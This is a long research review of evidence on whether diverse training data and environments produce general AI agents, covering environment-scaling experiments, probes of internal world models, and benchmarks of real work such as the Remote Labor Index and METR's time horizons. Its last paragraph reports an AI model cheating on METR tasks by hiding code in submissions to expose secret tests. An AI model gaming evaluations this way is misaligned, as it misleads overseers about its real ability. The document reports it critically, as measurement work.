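A new instruction in a familiar environment is only slightly new, like a different shopping list for the same shop. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) expresses the difference mathematically. If V(E) is an agent's expected reward in environment E, practising more tasks in a single environment E₀ raises V(E₀). A general agent needs a high value of

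J = the average of V(E) over a whole range of environments E.

The first can rise while the second stays flat, for example if the agent learns where one particular shop puts its buttons.

An environment that an agent hasn't trained in may not be entirely new to it, because its language model's pretraining data may have described that environment. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) avoids this problem by inventing fictional worlds. Agents practise answering questions by searching for facts about one such world, and the researchers then test them on newly generated worlds that share no facts with any of their training data. The agents did about as well in the new worlds as in the one they had practised on, even when the new world was ten times larger. Agents built on Qwen2.5 models also made more searches when questions required more steps. The agents had therefore learned how to search rather than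 simply memorising the answers. But every world posed the same kind of task, so the tests didn't require a new skill.

A truly held-out task would differ from the training tasks in its facts, rules, available actions and kind of goal. Few experiments change all four at once, though the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 come closer than most.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

The most direct test of transfer comes from some of the same researchers. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train each agent in one of five environments, then tested it in all five. WebShop is a simulated shop, and SearchQA requires agents to answer questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, agents make items from the game Minecraft. ALFWorld has household chores described in text, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. The table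 gives the 7-billion-weight model's scores, with the training environment in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
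| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Agents gained about 41 points on average in the environment they trained in, but only 3.4 points in the others. In 5 of the 20 unfamiliar combinations, they did worse than with no training. A smaller model with 3 billion weights showed much the same pattern.

Transfer was best between environments that needed the same skill. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, because both involve searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list. Training on a second environment as well did not always prevent this harm. An agent trained on TextCraft and then on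 BabyAI scored 23.0 on WebShop, compared with 38.3 after TextCraft alone.

These results are evidence against the idea that training an agent to act in one environment makes it better at acting in all others. They are weaker evidence against the claim that varied training produces general agents, because one or two environments provide very little variety.

### From a few environments to thousands

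Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, tested variety on a larger scale. They wrote 400 programs, or "environments", by hand. Each generates one type of problem, such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles or finding integrals, and checks the answers. The researchers trained each of four language models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better on the unfamiliar types of problem when they had trained on more environments.

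The models trained on few environments lacked variety rather than data, since even one environment can generate unlimited problems. The network in the earlier experiment that had many examples of too few hidden tasks was limited in the same way. Each environment also became harder once the model solved 90% of its hardest current problems, which kept training from stalling.

Training on all 400 environments also modestly improved results on outside tests, raising a small model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training, which already covered about 136,000 varied problems, added only 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computation. However, most of the environments are like puzzles, in which the model gives an answer and receives a reward without having to act over many steps in a changing world.

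Tool-using agents do face such changes. An agent booking a flight checks for a seat, buys the ticket and then updates a calendar, and each action alters what it will find later. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, built environments for this kind of work automatically. One AI agent collects real data on a topic from the web and turns it into a database. Another writes tools for reading and changing that database, and tests that the tools must pass. A language model then writes tasks, and the system keeps only those that a trial agent completes in at least two of five attempts. The project produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. *ToolVerse* (2026) reports a similar but smaller experiment.

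| Experiment | Training environments | Test | With fewer | With more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-World* | 0 and 1,978 | Average on parts of several tool-use benchmarks | 18.4% | 38.5% |
| *ToolVerse* | 100 and 422 | BFCL-v3 | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| *ToolVerse* | 100 and 422 | τ²-Bench | 27.3% | 32.4% |

Some of the gain in the first row, which looks the most impressive, may come from learning to use tools in the required format, because that row compares extensive training with none. Returns also diminished after about 500 environments. The *ToolVerse* comparison is fairer because both agents had trained on many environments, and its gains were much smaller. Most of the improvement on τ²-Bench came between 200 and 300 environments, which suggests that the choice of environments mattered as well as the number.

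*EnvFactory* (2026) also found that performance improved across three model sizes as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then 85. It describes the smaller second gain as diminishing returns, but the evidence for this is weak because the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10.

Two studies from October 2026 tried to separate the effect of more varied training data from the effect of more data. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained 849 models of four sizes, varying the number of tools, databases and tasks. As the total amount of data grew, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks.

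For one model with 7 billion weights, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted scaling exponents of 0.38 for the number of environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for trajectories. If these describe how the error rate falls, as such exponents usually do, doubling the number of environments would cut errors by about 23% (2^(−0.38) ≈ 0.77), compared with 15% for doubling tasks and 7% for doubling trajectories. The order was the same in all 21 settings tested. Rewarding intermediate steps helped as much as collecting 1.4 to 2.1 times as many trajectories, but it didn't change the advantage of having more environments.

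These controlled comparisons are the best support so far for a link between variety and general ability in agents, and they show that variety has benefits that quantity alone can't provide. But the environments and the tests mostly involve similar work, such as calling functions and looking up records, and even there the results are uneven. Training in thousands of environments did not make up for the weaknesses of a small model. The version of *Agent-World*'s agent with 8 billion weights scored 61.8% on τ²-Bench but only 8.9% on MCP-Mark, another tool-use benchmark, where GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%.

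Agents can also come to depend on the harness they were trained with. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that work on scaling up tasks and environments often keeps the same harness throughout, and proposes varying the harness as well. Varying it is sensible, given how badly the BabyAI agent did without its list of valid actions.

### Robots and video games

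Varied training data is hard to collect for physical robots, because somebody has to record each movement on a real machine, and machines differ in their arms and cameras. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled recordings from 21 institutions, with more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, and used them to train models called RT-X by imitation.

The most informative test measured whether one robot could use skills that appeared only in another robot's data. A model trained on the pooled data succeeded about three times as often as a similar model trained without them. When the researchers removed the other robot's recordings, much of the gain disappeared. This is good evidence that skills transfer between robot bodies, but the pooled data helped mainly because they contained the missing skills, and much less because their variety taught the robot to invent them.

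*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in 3D video games, using the image on the screen. The team tested it in two games it had not trained on, the survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 completed non-trivial tasks in both, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, struggled. The researchers suggest that the new agent is approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time.

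It is hard to say how much of this came from varied practice. SIMA 2 is built around Gemini, Google's large language model, and SIMA 1 was not, so the two agents differ in much more than the number of games they trained on. SIMA 2 had not practised Minecraft, but Gemini had probably been trained on many online guides to it. This hardly weakens the claim that agents built on language models can become more general, since such agents are meant to use what the model learned from text. But it makes the result much weaker evidence for the benefits of training across many games.

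### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that training on human data has given language models "a sweeping level of generality", but they argue that human data will not be enough for what comes next. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

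1. Imitating people can reproduce human abilities, but it is unlikely to produce superhuman ones in important fields.
2. Developers have already used most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will.
3. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie beyond what people already know, so no existing record contains them.
4. Progress therefore requires a source of data that improves as the agent does, and the agent's own experience is such a source.

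The pair write that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

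Silver and Sutton want agents to learn in one continuous stream over months or years, instead of in short conversations with nothing carried over from one to the next. They also want rewards to come from what happens in the world. For example, people who eat a cake can report how it tastes, while an expert who only reads the recipe has to guess whether it is good. This fits Sutton's older view that the biggest advances in AI have come from systems that learn with massive computation and little built-in human knowledge, as summarised in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying existing knowledge leaves open how an AI can "learn for itself to solve problems".

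The argument doesn't refute the claim that large, diverse data can produce general capabilities, because its first and third steps concern superhuman ability and AGI requires only about the level of a person. The third step is also too strong if it means that old records can't lead to new results. A model disproved the unit distance conjecture by combining known tools, although reinforcement learning may have taught it to combine them that way.

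Their more damaging argument is that records of other people's actions rarely show an agent the consequences of its own mistakes. The AgentGym agents improved a great deal once they could act for themselves. If "data" means human records that developers collect in advance, these experiments suggest that training on them is at least an inefficient way to produce a capable agent.

Proponents can still count experience as more data, since the model trains on trajectories as sequences of tokens, but this widens their claim. Developers can describe a fixed dataset and test whether it is sufficient, whereas the data from experience depend on which environments they build, how they define rewards and what the agent happens to try. If anything an agent can learn from counts as data, no failure could show that data weren't enough. The wider claim would have to specify the environments and rewards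 to be useful.

Rewards may be the harder part. Zeng and colleagues leave creative writing and open-ended research for future work, because no program can score them reliably and it is unclear how to control their difficulty. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post that largely agrees with Silver and Sutton, stresses that an agent's experience contains more than rewards. For example, an agent that fails to bake a cake gets a low reward, but it might also see that the oven was cold.

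### Learning that lasts

The agents in the experiments above do all their learning before anyone uses them. Silver and Sutton's agents would keep learning afterwards, which researchers call continual learning. GPT-4 could not do this. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to give an agent memory: further training of the weights, a long or compressed prompt, and a separate store that the agent manages.

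Changing an agent's weights to teach it new skills can make it lose old ones. Xi and colleagues tested this by training agents in one environment after another. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained only on TextCraft. Its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. Agents trained on all five environments in turn did about as well as one trained on a mixture of them, though they forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA than of the other three.

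This is encouraging but a long way from learning on the job. The researchers chose the environments, let the agent repeat each task many times and gave it a clear reward. A new AI assistant in an office may hear only once that a client dislikes phone calls, and it gets no reward for remembering.

*SIMA 2* describes an agent that learned new skills in an unfamiliar game from its own play, without further human demonstrations. Gemini proposed the tasks and scored the attempts. The method depends on accurate scoring, which is easier for "chop down a tree" than for "run this project well".

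Keeping the lessons outside the model avoids forgetting altogether. In *EnvHarness* (2026), the model's weights stay fixed, and the system extracts reusable skills from practice and retrieves them for later tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, 300 practice environments produced 15 skills. Choosing practice environments carefully helped more than adding more of them. For all four models tested, skills from environments aimed at the agent's current weaknesses raised the success rate by 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points more than skills from ordinary environments. Skills from ordinary benchmark environments led to a success rate of 52.1%, compared with 50.4% for skills from automatically generated environments that ignored the agent's weaknesses.

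An agent can reuse a stored skill for as long as the file containing it exists. But it must retrieve the right skill when it needs it, and storing skills doesn't make the underlying model better at learning. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of ordinary use while its weights kept changing, so there is the least evidence for the kind of learning that Silver and Sutton consider most important.

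## Evidence from inside the models

An agent that does well in a simulated shop may have learned how shops work, or only some habits that happen to succeed there, and its success rate doesn't show which. The same problem affects the claim that learning to predict data leads a network to represent the world that produced the data, but researchers can test this claim more directly by examining the numbers the network computes. They need the network's weights to do this, and OpenAI keeps GPT-4's private, so outsiders have worked on open models and on small networks they trained themselves.

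### Probes and interventions

For every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers, leaving the network itself unchanged. To find out whether a language model represents latitude, for example, they run thousands of place names through it, record the activations h at one layer, and look for weights w and a constant b that make

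predicted latitude = w · h + b

as accurate as possible. They then test the probe on other place names. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0.

A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A mechanic can judge an engine's speed from its sound, though the engine makes no use of the sound. The probe may also learn some of the information during its own training. If a network represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn every country's latitude, and the network would appear to have a map.

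To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers keep the input the same, change the activations so that the probe detects a different fact, and let the network finish its calculation. If the output changes to match the new fact, the network was probably using that information. Any large disturbance can change the output, so *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the edit with equally large changes in random directions.

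### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to a network that predicts moves in Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network, called Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers retrained it after removing every game that used one particular opening out of the four possible, the error rate was still only 0.02%, which shows that it had not simply memorised games.

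They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes like the one above misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7%, but about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the extra layer alone does not explain their accuracy. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes also work if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

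Li and colleagues intervened by changing the network's activations so that the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In another thousand positions, which no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The results for these unreachable positions are the best evidence that the network was using a representation of the board, because it could not have memorized the right moves for them.

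In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the search for an internal representation of the board with seven language models, including Llama 2, and reported accuracy of up to 99%. But Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules, and a network can be trained on millions of games.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

The best-known study of a model trained on ordinary text is *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023). They ran the names of places, people, artworks and news headlines through Llama 2 and used linear probes to predict where or when each belonged. With the largest version (70 billion weights), R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. It was only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of them obscure. The version with 7 billion weights scored lower on all six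 datasets.

To test whether the map came from the probe rather than the model, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. This share averaged 16% for the missing countries, compared with 7% normally and 50% for random guesses. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to other places but not at the right coordinates. This is some evidence that the model has its own map, which the probe has to learn to translate into latitude and longitude.

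Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked dates. Fixing one of these neurons at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This shows the neuron affects answers about dates, but it is a much narrower test than editing an Othello model's internal board. As they acknowledge, a map of places and dates is only an ingredient of a world model, because it doesn't predict how anything will change.

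### Manhattan's streets

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, keeping no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

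Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two stricter tests and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or north-east. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether it accepts different continuations after routes that lead to different corners. The table gives the scores on both tests, where 1 is perfect, and the share of routes that stayed valid when random detours replaced 10% of the turns.

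| Training routes | Tokens | Location probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.7 billion | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wandering | 4.7 billion | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, and the first found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. But the first two failed almost completely when detours took them off their usual routes. The third performed much better, though it also made more mistakes when detours replaced three quarters of the turns.

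The team also drew the street map implied by the third network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the team drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned Manhattan's street map.

That conclusion was wrong, at least for the third network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in its activations. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the taxi's position to put it next to its destination, the network's next turn reached the destination in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. A separate "goal compass" represented the direction of the destination. When they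 removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The network learned a good map but sometimes misidentified its current location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their signals overlap, which researchers call superposition. On a long trip, while the destination is still far away, the signal for the current corner weakens, and the signal for another corner can mask it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the other corner but not at the current one. Such trips were rare in training, where routes typically started 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63–90%, depending on the type of failure. The original comparison with random errors was misleading, possibly because these errors are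 not random.

The compression test was misleading for a similar reason. In 94 pairs of routes that failed it, Beckmann and colleagues found that the network had located both routes at the correct corner and that the errors came later in the trip. But they analyzed in detail only the network trained on random wandering, so their results don't show that the two weaker networks also had good maps.

### Orbits without Newton's law

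Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network can progress from predicting events to finding the law behind them. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained this with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens), predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. After further training to predict the force on each planet, it still predicted the forces poorly. A search for the formula that best matched its force predictions found a different one for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every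 time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because a light planet's path doesn't reveal its mass. To compensate, the researchers gave the network two true forces from each test system. The unfairness doesn't seem to explain the failure, because the network also did badly in a separate test on our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that mass no longer mattered.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of it to how the network received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The tokens did not encode which intervals were close together, so the network had to learn this, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own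 errors.

The result then depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (0.9). With only the last two positions, which are enough to work out a planet's velocity, the force score rose to 0.999 and the ellipse score fell to about 0.9. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up, with one planet per system, and they didn't edit the activations to check whether the network used the force to make its predictions.

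The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods. Sutskever had argued that better prediction requires learning about whatever produced the data. Here the better predictor learned a real pattern, the ellipse, but represented the force that produces it less precisely. An ellipse is enough to predict a planet's path, but Newton's law also applies to a rocket that fires its engine.

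### What is known about larger models

GPT-4 showed a similar mix of success and inconsistency in the 2024 study, where Vafa and colleagues gave it logic puzzles about three people in three seats. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" describe the same arrangement, so any further statement that is possible after one should also be possible after the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. The low score suggests that it did not track the possible arrangements consistently, though the taxi case shows that a low score can have other causes.

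The 2025 study included a small test of the reasoning models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most results were poor, although these models had surely trained on many explanations of Newton's law. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the models had to recognise that the law was relevant.

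In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a structure they first encounter in a prompt. They placed unrelated words on a grid and gave each model a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring cells. In four open models, the activations came to reflect the grid's layout. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two cells below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new case. On a 16-cell grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could follow the rule but made little use of the layout they had represented. Leading reasoning models did better, but not reliably.

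The latest models can also write a world model as a program, as GPT-6 Astra did for a maze in ARC-AGI-3. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol produced 134 valid programs in 135 attempts to describe games. Only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version, and the differences were mostly things the models had added. Such programs show what a model can build on request, and a harness can run and correct them, but they don't show what the network represents internally.

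### LeCun's proposal

LeCun would rather design a world model into the system than rely on next-token prediction to produce one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system of separate modules. One turns what the system senses into an abstract description of the situation, s. A world model f predicts the next situation after each possible action, and a cost module C rates how bad each predicted situation would be. The system then searches for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise

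C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

The world model would learn largely from video, much as infants learn by watching. It would predict the abstract description rather than every pixel, because a driver needs to know where the next car will be but not how each leaf will move. The paper was a proposal and included no experiments.

The taxi network weakens the case for designing these parts by hand, since it developed a map, a sense of position and a compass from next-token prediction alone. Richens and colleagues' theorem also implies that a sufficiently general agent has a world model whether or not anyone designed one. But Liu and colleagues' results give LeCun some support. Their network represented the force precisely only after they restricted what it could use, although it was still a transformer that learned by prediction. A separate world model would not prevent errors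 from compounding either. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models used as simulators, notes that accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee reliable predictions over many steps.

### Whether text can give words their meaning

Ma and colleagues object on more basic grounds that even a perfect map inside a language model would not be about anything. Their title, *Brain in a Vat*, comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a computer feeds a brain signals that imitate a normal life. The brain uses the word "vat" fluently, but Putnam argued that the word does not refer to real vats because the brain has never had any contact with them. Ma and colleagues think language models are in the same position, because a model can explain each word only with more words, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

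One reply is that people also use many words for things they have had no direct contact with. Putnam himself could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he argued that his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community whose experts could tell them apart. A model's words might get their meaning in the same way, from the people who wrote its training text. A model's lack of eyes and hands doesn't settle whether it can belong to such a community, which is disputed.

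The other reply is to give models more than text. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, people now use "LLM" for models that also process images and commands to tools. Images connect words to how things look, and acting shows the model what happens when it intervenes, which is closer to what Ma and colleagues want. But Putnam's brain also receives images and acts, all within a simulation. By his argument, practice in a video game would not ground the word "tree" in real trees. A robot that stacks blocks is better placed, as is an agent like Codex, because the blocks and files they change are real.

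The objection matters less for AGI than for the theory of meaning. A brain in a vat could reason as well as anyone, so a lack of reference would not by itself make a system less capable. Ma and colleagues also make the testable prediction that models which merely compress static knowledge do not know how to act in novel situations. GPT-4's failures fit this prediction. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence against such a limit on language models in general. It is not evidence against the value of learning by acting, since Astra's training may have included a lot of such learning.

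### What partial world models mean for the data claim

Proponents are right that prediction can produce more than surface statistics. Othello-GPT and the taxi network both developed and used representations of a world they had only indirect data about. The taxi study also supports the emphasis on variety. The second network was much bigger than the first and had 14 times as many training tokens, because the street lengths were altered, but it scored no better overall on the two stricter tests. Training on random wandering improved the scores a lot, presumably because it includes turns that a sensible driver would never make. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games did well on the stricter tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, though it also had far fewer games to learn from.

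This is a problem for the 2023 argument, which relied on records of the real world, because much of what people write resembles the efficient routes. It leaves out the wrong turns, as recordings of skilled shoppers do.

The orbit experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that enough data is all a network needs. All 20 billion tokens came from a simulation of Newton's law, yet the network did not apply that law to a new task. Liu and colleagues got networks to learn either ellipses or forces from the same kind of data by changing how much of the past the networks could use. This fits the theoretical point that the same data can be enough for one kind of network but not another.

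A partial world model may be good enough for most purposes. People's mental maps of their own cities are also distorted, but they get around by reading street signs. A language model inside an agent can check a file or run a program instead of relying on its internal model. An imperfect world model is therefore less of a problem for the agent claim than for the data claim, provided the agent checks before it makes a serious mistake.

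## Agents doing real work

An agent can manage with an imperfect world model if it checks its results. Paid work is a good test of whether an agent checks its results, because a client who ordered an eight-minute video will reject an eight-second one, even if the agent did well on exams.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built mostly from jobs that freelancers had already been paid to do. The researchers recruited 358 people through the freelancing site Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 per sample. They rejected more than half of the samples, for instance because a job had required talking to the client, and added some projects from elsewhere. The final 240 projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half took the professional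 more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files and must do the job by itself. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority verdict counts, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

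The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded at 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of a total of about $144,000, so they were worth less than the average project. Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the results, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or empty files in 18%. One common fault was inconsistency, such as a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that could not check their own work, especially when this meant looking at it or trying it out.

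By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports this figure and results on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 51.4% |
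| Gemini 4 Carbon | not listed | 53.9% |

The four models tested on both benchmarks rank in the same order on each, though GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are almost tied. This fits the earlier finding that language models' skills tend to improve together. The matching order also makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 owes its lead entirely to practice on freelance projects, although its lead over Astra is much smaller on AutomationBench.

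The judging could become less reliable as agents improve. Judges have at most 20 minutes for a project that may have taken a professional a week, which is enough to spot an empty file but not to find a subtle error in an engineering drawing. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to disagree more often as the work becomes more complex. The 94.4% agreement they report is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because two judges who each accepted 2% of projects at random would agree 96% of the time.

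None of this could plausibly explain a rise from 6 projects to 99. But the overall rate doesn't show how evenly the successes are spread across the 23 kinds of work, which matters for generality. At launch, the few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code for interactive charts.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how an agent's chance of success depends on the length of a job, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't show. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the "time horizon". An agent's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according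 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8) = 4). Staff estimate the length when they have no reliable time. The tasks range from a few seconds to more than 20 hours, and most involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives a formula that can be rewritten as

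P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here t is the time people need, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the probability is one half. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Take Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two figures imply that β is about 0.6, and the curve then predicts:

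| Time a person needs | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |

The 80% horizon is so much shorter because the curve is shallow. Tasks must be about ten times shorter for the failure rate to fall from one in two to one in five. If β were 1.2, a model with the same 12-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

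Part of this shallowness comes from how METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitting method flattens the whole curve to account for those failures. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Since better results can lower the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, the measure is useful for long-term trends but not for ranking models that are close together.

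Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the following values from METR's data file as of October 2026. METR had last logged an update in May.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The last 50% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable.

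In June 2026 METR tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not settle on a 50% horizon because the model cheated so often. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would decide its score. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these numbers robust and gave no 80% horizon. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, makes sense for measuring work, because a program that only passes its tests isn't useful. But it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

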